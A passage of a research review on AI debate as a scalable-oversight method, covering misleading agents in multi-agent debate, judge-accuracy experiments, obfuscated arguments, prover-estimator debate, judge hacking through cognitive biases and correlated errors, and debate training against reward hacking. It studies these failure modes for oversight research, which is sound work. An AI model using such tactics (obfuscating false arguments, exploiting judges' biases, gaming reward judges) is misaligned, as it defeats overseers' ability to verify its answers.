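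Checking claims has had less success. Becker and colleagues also added an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote, which never raised accuracy. Chen and colleagues' collaborative protocol scored almost the same without its quotation check and two other features, but its debaters defended their own answers and none was deliberately misleading. A quotation check can catch an invented quotation but not an accurate one from a false document.

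*Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026) describes a system that improved agents' reasoning by hiding messages from the previous round that were probably wrong. In *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026), filtering messages restored part of the accuracy lost to a misleading participant, and training the honest agents to resist that participant restored nearly all of it. Tang and colleagues also found that their trained agents lost less accuracy than ordinary debaters when some participants were compromised. Training agents to resist persuasion may also make them ignore valid corrections, so a fair test has to measure both effects.

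Some designs give more weight to agents judged more reliable, for example because of past accuracy. If the weights apply only to the final vote, they don't prevent an unreliable agent from changing the other agents' answers during the debate. The most accurate participant also doesn't necessarily have the most influence. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, Grok-4.20 was among the least accurate of three models and revised only 1.3% of its own verdicts, yet Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning 324 times when changing a verdict.

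Keeping the first answers on record lets a system return to them if the debate goes wrong. The simplest rule is to always return to them. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, the vote on first answers was more accurate than the vote after debate in 21 of 30 combinations of group and task. With a deliberately misleading agent, it was more accurate in 18 of the 20 combinations that Amayuelas and colleagues tested. But always returning to the first answers, like stopping a debate early, loses the corrections that debate would have made.

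Including a strong honest model can also limit the damage. Nilayam and colleagues started with two honest Llama-3.1-70B agents and one misleading copy of the same model. On 30.8% of the questions that both honest agents initially got right, at least one of them ended up wrong. Replacing one honest Llama with GPT-OSS-120B reduced this to 6.1%. GPT-OSS-120B was far better at mathematics and counted as one of the two honest agents, so the improvement may come more from its ability than from its being a different model.

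### When a mixed group beats its best member

Agents that ignore one another are safe from bad speakers but can't learn from good ones. Nilayam and colleagues estimate how much a group gains from an honest newcomer with the formula

gain ≈ *κ* × max(0, *Γ*) × *ρ*

Here *Γ* is the newcomer's lead in accuracy over the model it joins. The second factor, *ρ*, is how often a wrong agent becomes right after the exchange if the newcomer started with the right answer, and *κ* is a fitted constant. Two Qwen-7B agents gained 7.9 points from a model with a 9.1-point lead and 16.9 points from one with a 21.5-point lead. *ρ* was about 60% in both cases. The formula had predicted gains of 6.6 and 15.1 points from results with other pairings.

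These gains bring weaker agents closer to the strongest one, but the group rarely overtakes it. In the five settings with complete data, the group's vote never exceeded the influential member's best accuracy in the same debate. On 5% to 23% of questions, the vote was wrong even though at least one agent had the right answer.

A debate that includes weaker models sometimes beats the stronger model alone. In three of the nine pairings with a stronger newcomer that Nilayam and colleagues tested, the group's vote beat the newcomer's own single answer. But they chose the best round afterwards, and the debates used 41 to 87 times as many tokens as one answer from the stronger model. In a small early trial by Du and colleagues, ChatGPT and Bard did better together than either did alone. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, two GPT-4o-mini agents and one Llama scored 94.6% on GSM8K after debate, compared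 with 93.2% for GPT-4o-mini alone. Three copies of GPT-4o-mini scored 94.4%, so nearly all of that gain was possible without the weaker model.

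## Whether a debate helps a weaker judge find the right answer

In judged debate, the two sides defend different answers and at most one is right, so at least one debater argues for a wrong answer by design, which would be a fault in discussion-style debate. Supporters of judged debate expect a judge who hears both sides to choose the right answer more often than a judge who hears one side or none. Most tests of this have used people or prompted models as debaters, without training them to win.

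### No gain when judges could read the text

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test that used people in every role. The multiple-choice questions came from QuALITY, a dataset about long passages, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Paid writers read a whole story and argued for one of two answers in up to 500 characters, adding one to three short quotations. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds with the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the arguments as well.

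The quotations made judges more accurate, but the arguments had no clear effect. Judges did best with the story and the quotations alone. A quarter of the workers who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

In the earlier study, the writers had not seen each other's arguments, so they could not rebut them. A follow-up by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes for each judgment. The judges were right on 74.8% of questions without arguments, 72.8% after the first round and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. When the researchers changed the payment to reward abstaining when unsure, judges were wrong on 13% to 14% of questions with or without arguments. None of the differences between judging with and without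 arguments was statistically significant.

### Gains when only the debaters could read it

Michael and colleagues took harder questions from the same source and hid the story from the judge. The debaters, most of them members of a university debate team, could reveal short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. The judge's score was

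*S* = log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who gives the right answer 90% after two extra rounds scores −0.25, and one who gives it only 10% scores −3.42. Declaring the question a toss-up at the start scores −1.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the design with models as debaters. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a program submitted the one it rated most persuasive. Debates and consultancies lasted three rounds and had the same total word limit. The table gives the judges' accuracy in both studies.

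| Debaters and judges | No help (%) | Consultancy (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, judged by people (Michael and colleagues) | – | 74 | 84 |
| GPT-4, judged by people (Michael and colleagues) | – | 80 | 78 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, judged by people (Khan and colleagues) | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, judged by models (Khan and colleagues) | 48 | 54 | 76 |

Three of the four rows show a gain of ten points or more over consultancy. The first gain is only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04). It comes from 154 debates and 96 consultancies that did not cover quite the same months or involve quite the same people. Human debates also averaged fewer rounds than human consultancies (2.7 compared with 4.0).

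The exception is the second row, where consultancy was not a hard test, because GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 60% of the time when a person did. GPT-4 was also a weak debater. About a third of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

The accuracy figures also don't show how often judges were confidently wrong. A judge who declared a toss-up at once would have scored −1, and in the study by Michael and colleagues, only the human debates had a better average, at −0.89. The averages in the other three conditions were between −1.16 and −1.24, even though judges ended up right about three times in four.

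Khan and colleagues also varied persuasiveness by using different models and changing how many versions of each argument they wrote. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because the extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. The judge became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive.

### Better evidence or better judgment

The two groups of experiments used similar questions but reached opposite results, most likely because they differed in what the judge could see. One question in the second experiment by Parrish and colleagues is about the main concern of an alien ship. The right answer is to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is to deliver them to bounty hunters. One of the writers objects that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge with the story at hand can check this without a debate.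 A judge who can't see the story can only wait for the other side to quote a mention of them, and if it never does, that is good evidence that the objection is correct.

Debate about a hidden text may help by giving the judge evidence rather than by improving the judge's reasoning. The benefit comes from which evidence the judge sees, not how much. In experiments by Michael and colleagues, judges did better with human debates than with human consultancies, even though the debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average and the consultancies revealed 5.8%. An opponent adds the passage that a dishonest consultant leaves out. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence from the consultant.

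Most of this benefit may not require the debaters to respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* compared debate with double consultancy, which leaves out refutation. On easy questions, judges were right 73.5% of the time with a single consultant, 82.2% with double consultancy and 82.5% with debate. On hard questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%, so refutation may have helped there.

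Delivering evidence is useful because a supervisor often can't read everything a model has read. But a more capable model may also reason in ways its supervisor can't follow even with all the facts. Experiments that hide a text from the judge don't show whether debate helps a supervisor evaluate that kind of reasoning.

### Small or no gains when nothing was hidden

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a Google DeepMind study, was the first broad test of that situation. It used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and images, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The debaters ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were models of equal or lower ability.

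Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. Where an article was hidden from the judge, debate also made judges more accurate than they were without help, but not more accurate than judges who could read the article. On the other tasks, debate gave judges a small advantage or none over answering alone, even when they were moderately weaker than the debaters. Changing the number of rounds made little difference.

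The study found a clearer advantage for debate when a model could choose which answer to defend. In "open consultancy", the consultant argues for the answer it prefers, and judges found it equally convincing whether that answer was right or wrong. In "open debate", one debater chooses an answer and the other must oppose it. Judges rejected far more of the wrong choices than in open consultancy, but accepted slightly fewer of the right ones. If the verdicts were used to train models, open debate would be less likely to reward a model for its mistakes.

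The judges may also have lacked skill at judging specifically, since developers train such models mainly to answer questions directly. The study suggests that training judges on debates could change the result.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often oversight succeeds as the gap in ability grows. They treated oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and rated both on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games in eleven. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in a debate game, and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in three other games, about hidden roles, sabotaged code and war strategy. The games have different rules, so the ranking is weak evidence that debate is the best method. More importantly,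 all four rates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger.

### When two experts may change their minds

Judges did even worse with ordinary debate in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The test used 620 very hard multiple-choice questions, selected from three benchmarks, on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

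In debate, each expert had to defend its first answer for five turns. In the alternative, "disagreement resolution", the experts worked together:

1. Each expert reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the specific premise or step on which they disagree.
2. It reconsiders how likely each answer is, and then keeps its own answer or adopts the other's.
3. The exchange stops when the experts agree, or after five turns.
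4. The judge reads the transcript and answers the question.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Double consultancy | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Better expert alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Comparing debate with the judge's own 19.6% overstates how much debate helps, because the judge alone has to choose from all the options, whereas a debate narrows the choice to two, one of which is always right. Tossing a coin between the two experts' answers would score 50%, so the debates themselves didn't help these judges choose between them. Judges did almost eight points better when they read two independent arguments instead.

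Disagreement resolution scored highest of the methods that involved a judge, at 62.1%, but the judge contributed very little. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, the judge, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 such cases. The score therefore measures how often the two experts agree on the right answer, and it is slightly below the 64.6% that a user would get by always trusting the better expert. If the experts agreed on a wrong answer, the judge would almost always accept it. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are honest and warn about such "agreement traps".

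The method also did badly on the hardest benchmark with the first pair of experts, scoring about 38% compared with about 57% for double consultancy. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution, which suggests that a debate helps only judges who can follow it.

### Five pairs of critics and judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to find out when debate helps. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy, the critic, says whether it agrees with the solution and why. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The researchers hid nothing from the judge and assigned no sides. The baseline is an open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

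The problems had answers that a program could check. One set contained 976 programming problems from CodeContests+. The other was ARC-AGI-2, 120 puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one.

The study scored judges by macro-F1, the average of their F1 scores for recognising correct and incorrect solutions. This measure penalises a judge that accepts every solution. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of only 43%, because its F1 is 86% for correct solutions and zero for incorrect ones.

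The table shows how many problems each model solves alone and how much debate improved the judge's macro-F1 over consultancy. The last column gives the share of reviewed correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, first in consultancy and then in debate.

| Debater and judge | Problems | Debater / judge alone (%) | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked: consultancy / debate (%) |
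|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7 / 65.2 | +14.0 | 99 / 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | ARC | 62.5 / 12.5 | +14.0 | 88 / 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | ARC | 60.5 / 28.8 | +15.7 | 100 / 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7 / 59.0 | +1.4 | 82 / 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2 / 52.0 | −0.2 | 67 / 53 |

Only the first three gains are statistically significant. Rerunning the first pair with a simpler judge prompt gave a gain of 7.3 points, so Elasky and colleagues put the range for the successful pairs at 7 to 16 points.

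With the successful pairs, the share of incorrect solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many correct ones as before. Reducing wrong approvals is more valuable than reducing wrong rejections if the verdicts are used to train a model, because approving an incorrect solution rewards the reasoning that produced it. A consultant made judges more likely to approve any solution, whereas a critic could give them a specific reason to reject one, such as an input on which the program fails.

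### When a critic is useful

Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic must tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than the judge can from the solution alone. The judge must also check the critic's claims rather than just summarise them.

The two unsuccessful pairs met neither part. Their critics classified solutions about as well as their judges did, scoring 0.7 points higher in the smaller Qwen pair and slightly lower in the gpt-oss pair. Their judges also checked less after a critic had spoken. With gpt-oss, the share of correct verdicts that rested on the judge's own checking fell from 82% to 31%.

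In all five pairs, the debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this advantage alone is not enough to make its criticism useful to a judge.

A further experiment supports the first part of the condition, since debate helped less when the judge was better able to find the errors itself. Replacing the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B one raised the judge's score in consultancy from 69.2% to 80.5%, but its score in debate only from 83.3% to 83.7%. The gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3.

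The simpler prompt had a similar effect. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own test of the solution, which seems to have led the smaller judge to reject correct solutions in consultancy. Part of the 14-point gain therefore came from a weak baseline. With both the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, the gain was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. The team did not rerun the ARC pairs with a simpler prompt, so the gains for those pairs may be too high for the same reason.

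Rebuttals did not help the judges. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement scored about the same as judges who read the full debate, and for the successful pairs, judges in the two conditions gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. A second consultant was not a substitute for the critic. On the programming problems, adding one raised the judge's score by 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pair, which may be chance, and lowered it by 5.6 points for the smaller pair. The useful part of the debate was one independent check, which takes much less computation than several rounds.

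Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Both ARC pairs succeeded but only one of the three programming pairs did, so the difference could come from the type of problem or from the models' general ability. Whenever one part of the condition failed, the other did too, so the results don't show whether a good critic would help a judge who does not check. The experiments with the unsuccessful pairs could also have missed a real gain of up to about three to five points.

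The successful judges scored within three points of the critic itself, so a program that copied the critic's verdict would have done about as well. Copying is fine if the critic is honest, and in these experiments the prompt asked it for its real opinion. But supervisors use debate because they can't assume the critic is honest. The experiments don't test whether judges can benefit from a critic that sometimes misleads them.

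### When the answer key is wrong

Results like these also depend on a reliable answer key. In earlier debates on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, Elasky and colleagues found that judges approved 90% of the solutions that failed the tests, compared with 30% when judges saw only the solution. Many of those solutions were actually right. One task asked for a series covering every day in a range, including both end dates. From 1 to 10 January that is ten days, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters answered ten and the judge agreed, so all three were marked wrong.

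An automated review found at least one problem in 646 of the 1,140 tasks, though not all of the problems affected the verdict. A debate brings out ambiguities in a task, so a faulty benchmark can make debate look worse than a method that leaves them hidden. In mathematics, a test can instead make debate look better than it is. In one debate, the critic accepted an important step without checking it, but the final answer was right, so a test of the final answer alone would count the debate as a success.

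### Judges who already have an opinion

Unlike the judges in the hidden-story experiments, real supervisors often have an opinion before they begin. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) therefore recorded what human judges believed about claims on COVID-19 and climate change, and how confident they were, before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy. Both debaters ran on GPT-4o and could cite reference sources, and the judge could question either of them.

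*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with less familiar subjects and found larger gains for people than the earlier study had. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments. For example, a participant might believe that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. One debater would then argue that the United States restricted supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other would argue that the country only funded exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates, with three turns of up to 100 words each.

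The study included 507 people, but its main result comes from 92 of them.

| What participants read | People | Right before (%) | Right after (%) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 1.0 |
| Debate, same question afterwards | 92 | 41.3 | 57.6 | 0.028 |
| Debate, related question afterwards | 89 | 50.6 | 58.4 | 1.0 |

The 16-point gain, from 41.3% to 57.6%, is large, but more than half of it only brings the group up to the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. Initial accuracy was low because the researchers balanced each group so that about half of its members held a false belief about the general subject, and wrote the false statements to fit that belief. The final 57.6% is 53 people out of 92, seven more than guessing would produce on average, and a group of this size could reach that by luck.

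The direction in which people changed their answers is better evidence. Of the 54 people who started with the wrong statement, 19 switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who started with the right one switched away. If people had guessed again at random, about half of each group would have changed. With consultancy, slightly more people switched to the wrong statement than to the right one, yet average confidence still rose by 16 points, more than it did with debate.

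Two other groups in the study read the same kind of debate before a group discussion. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither rise was significant by itself. Across all three groups, with 324 members in total, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of about ten points, to a level clearly above chance, is probably a better estimate of the effect than the headline figure.

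The evidence doesn't support Carro and colleagues' further claim that the benefit transfers to related questions. People who read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject were right 58.4% of the time, which is not significantly different from guessing (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). Carro and colleagues point out that this group did about as well as the group that answered the original question, but the uncertainty in that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, which is too wide to show that the two groups did equally well.

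### Votes and discussions among judges

The study's highest accuracy, 65.3%, comes from simulated votes. The researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated what each group would have chosen if confident members' votes counted for more. With this weighting, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With equal votes, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%.

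This is close to what voting alone would produce. If three independent people are each right 58.6% of the time, their majority is right 62.8% of the time. The debate improved the individual judgments, and taking the majority added a few more points, as it does with independent answers from language models.

Discussion between judges did not measurably improve their accuracy. In groups of two to four people who talked for three to ten minutes after the debate, accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%. When a person instead discussed the question with two language models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

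### Model judges gained less

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models. The table shows models that answered from their own knowledge.

| Judge | Right before (%) | Right after (%) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | 0.068 |
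| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | below 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 gained significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 lost six points, which narrowly missed significance, and it lost about eight after a consultancy. Gemma, a very small model, started well above chance and finished slightly below it.

In a second set of tests, half the judges were prompted to hold the true general belief and half the false one, as with the human participants. GPT-4o gained 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10, while Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed. These results are hard to interpret because the judges were instructed both to answer from an assigned point of view and to give it up if the debate gave them good reasons. A change of answer may show how a model balances these two instructions rather than whether an argument convinced it.

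Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. The larger models probably knew most of these facts from their training, so a debate could add little and might mislead them. This resembles the hidden-text explanation, except that the judge already has the facts from memory instead of from reading the story. The explanation fits the larger models better than it fits Gemma, which knew less and still lost 25 points. Gemma may have been too weak to judge the arguments, and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* also found that debate could fail when judges were much weaker than the debaters.

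The comparison also shows that people who had read a debate were still less accurate than most of the models were without one. People chose the true statement about 59% of the time after reading a debate, while five of the six models in the table did so at least 84% of the time before reading anything.

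## Whether honest argument wins when debaters are trained to persuade

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train models, but most of those experiments included no training. Rewarding a debater for convincing the judge makes it honest only if telling the truth remains the best way to beat a skilled opponent.

### The complexity argument

Irving and colleagues support this premise with a theorem from complexity theory. A judge working alone can solve the problems in the class P, where the number of steps needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. With one statement from a debater, the judge can also handle problems in NP, such as whether a huge sudoku has a solution, because the debater can supply the solution for the judge to check. With two debaters who take turns, the judge can decide everything in PSPACE, where the memory needed grows no faster than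 a fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. One example is working out perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

Another of their examples is counting the primes up to a given number. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice claims there are 26. Bob asks for her counts for 1 to 50 and 51 to 100, where the true numbers are 15 and 10. Her two counts must add up to 26, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and they repeat the process on that half. After seven halvings a single number remains, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. For a number with 100 digits, 333 halvings are enough, although no computer could go through all the numbers below it.

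The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally and that the judge makes no mistake at the last step. It also covers only questions that debaters can break down into steps the judge can check. To play optimally and catch Alice, Bob has to know the true count in each half, which is far beyond any computer for a 100-digit number. If he can't tell which half is wrong, Alice may win with a false claim.

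### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false answer with a 100-step argument that has one flawed step. The honest debater knows for other reasons that the answer is false, but finding the flawed step would take an infeasible amount of computation. If the debate focuses on a single step, the honest debater has to guess which one is flawed, with a 1% chance of being right.

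The judge can't do much better. If one step in a 100-step argument is flawed, ten random checks will miss it 90% of the time. A judge who starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed will consider it only 52.6% likely to be sound after ten checks find no error. To have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, the judge must check 95 steps, so the debate saves almost no work. The honest debater can insist that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument.

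An obfuscated argument supports a false claim with so many steps that the false one is hard to find. Barnes and Christiano described the problem in 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics questions. They found that they could build such arguments for all the questions they were studying. To defend a false claim F, for example, a debater can choose a statement A that seems about 50% likely and assert both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false: the first if A is false, and the second if A is true. The debater can then defend each of them in the same way. After seven rounds there are 128 statements, and only one is false.

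Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example with prime numbers. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that the claim is false, but no known method finds the factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims of each interval that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to find a factor to say which.

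### Two protocols that limit obfuscation

One solution is to make debaters write out the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that under such rules the debater with the right answer needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem. The number of human judgments also stays the same however long the computation is. For example, a person helping to train a model to draft contracts would need to read only a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was. The results also hold when human judgments vary at random.

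In the hundred-step example, an opponent that can repeat the whole computation finds the first step that differs from its own and asks the judge about that step. In the prime example, Alice would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which is impossible. The disadvantage is that the argument must be long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the requirement to documenting how and why every part of a large program works before anyone has objected. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a study of similar proofs, removes the opponent and has a single model prove its answer to the judge.

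Prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, lets debaters zoom in on part of an argument but no longer requires the second debater to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, states how likely the answer is to be yes.
2. Alice supports her answer with a few subclaims.
3. Bob states how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
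4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. The debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim, until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

At the last step, Alice's payoff is *a*(*v* − *p*), where *p* is Bob's probability and *v* is 1 if the person judges the subclaim true and 0 otherwise. The factor *a* is +1 if Alice said that *p* was too low and −1 if she said it was too high. In earlier rounds, she earns smaller payoffs for predicting how Bob's estimates contradict one another.

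In the hundred-step example, Bob can say that the answer is false, that exactly one step is wrong, and that each step is 99% likely to be right. These estimates are consistent with one another. If Alice can't find the flaw either, she has to pick a step at random. When she says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 if the step is right and loses 0.99 if it is wrong, so on average she gets

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

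Alice therefore gains nothing on average from obfuscation. But Bob could give the same estimates for an honest argument whose steps are all correct. An honest Alice would then gain 0.01 in every debate, while a dishonest one would gain 0.01 in 99 debates out of 100 and lose 0.99 in the other. It would take about a hundred debates for the difference to show up in training.

The theory handles this with a condition called stability. Suppose each subclaim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong. An argument is *ρ*-stable if its conclusion then changes with a probability of at most *ρε*, for every *ε*. The hundred-step argument has *ρ* = 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to fail. By contrast, *ρ* is only 4 for the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective when two-thirds of them do, because a quarter of the favourable studies would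 have to be wrong to remove the majority. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as *ρ*ᵈ, where *d* is the number of levels of subclaims. With three levels, that is about 64 debates for *ρ* = 4 and a million for *ρ* = 100.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice earns a positive payoff against any estimator if her argument is stable and she can answer all its subclaims. They also prove that if Alice is dishonest, some estimator can keep her average payoff low with computation comparable to hers, whether or not the argument is stable. The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments that depend on every detail, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

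The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find it. It builds the estimator with a procedure that needs the right answers, which only an exponential amount of computation could provide. The bound on the estimator's size also includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so a real debate would have to split the hundred steps over several rounds. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, whose definition of stability did not work.

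### How little the judge has to read

Human judges have limited time, so the number of judgments matters as well as their difficulty. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) introduces debate query complexity, the number of bits of the transcript that a judge has to inspect. For a question of *n* bits, the problems that a judge can decide by inspecting at most on the order of log *n* bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slight extension of PSPACE. Doubling the length of the question therefore adds only a fixed number of bits for the judge to inspect.

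This result concerns ideal debates, and it still requires debaters with unlimited computing power to reach all of PSPACE. It also makes each judgment more important, because one misreading can reverse a verdict that depends on a few bits of a long transcript.

### Errors that a debater can exploit

A judge's systematic mistakes are more dangerous than its random ones because a debater can learn to exploit them. Random mistakes add noise to training but tend to cancel out. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of simple claims, always the same ones. If the judge sees a random claim, the verdict is wrong 1% of the time. But if a dishonest debater can rest the case on any of 100 different false claims, the chance that the judge will wrongly accept at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

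Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), as summarised by Carro and colleagues, warn that such errors could let dishonest debaters win, a problem they call judge hacking. They suggest diverse juries as a possible remedy. Tests of judges therefore have to include the claims that a debater would seek out, because a judge that is accurate on ordinary claims may still get these wrong.

Human judges have weak spots that a debater can exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater in each debate used a cognitive bias to influence the judge. That debater persuaded 121 of 196 judges (62%), and only 30% of the judges could tell afterwards which debater had used the bias. Of the eight judges who based their decision on inconsistencies in a story, only two chose that debater. Attention to logic may protect a judge, but eight people are too few to establish this.

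A jury helps only if its members make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly the errors of model judges were correlated when they rated other models' responses. For juries of copies of one Qwen3 model, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97. For copies of stronger MiniMax models it was about 0.7. A standard formula from statistics converts a correlation *c* into the number of independent judges that *n* correlated judges are worth:

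*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.05 independent ones, and nine with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to 1.4. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than independent judges would have. In tests by Carro and colleagues, larger panels of model judges were no more accurate than small ones. Better judges may help more than additional ones. Changing the order of the answers changed the MiniMax models' verdicts in 12% to 15% of cases, compared with 32% for the smallest Qwen3 model, and meaningless padding influenced the MiniMax models much less.

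### Training debaters on hidden stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports an early training experiment, again with stories that the judge could not read. A model learned from pairs of speeches in which one was more convincing than the other. Against other versions from the same training, the initial model won 31% of rounds and the final model won 67%.

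The judge became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning. Training a consultant raised how often the judge sided with it from 36% to 50%, but did not make the judge more accurate. Khan and colleagues had found a similar contrast without training. We can infer little from either result about disputes in which both sides and the judge have the same facts.

### Training a solver and a critic

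Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge scores outputs and training reinforces those with high scores. The trained model can learn to get high scores without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that model judges for mathematics are easy to exploit even on GSM8K. The exploits were ordinary wrong solutions, so a filter for strange-looking text would not have caught them.

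Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic prevents reward hacking. Their model, similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned two roles. As solver it answered competition-style mathematics problems, and as critic it argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as judge. It read both texts and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge did not learn during the experiment. It could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself, and the solver soon exceeded that score.

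| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy of the solver (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge who reads only the solution | 72.6 |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7 |
| Program with the answer key | 77.3 |

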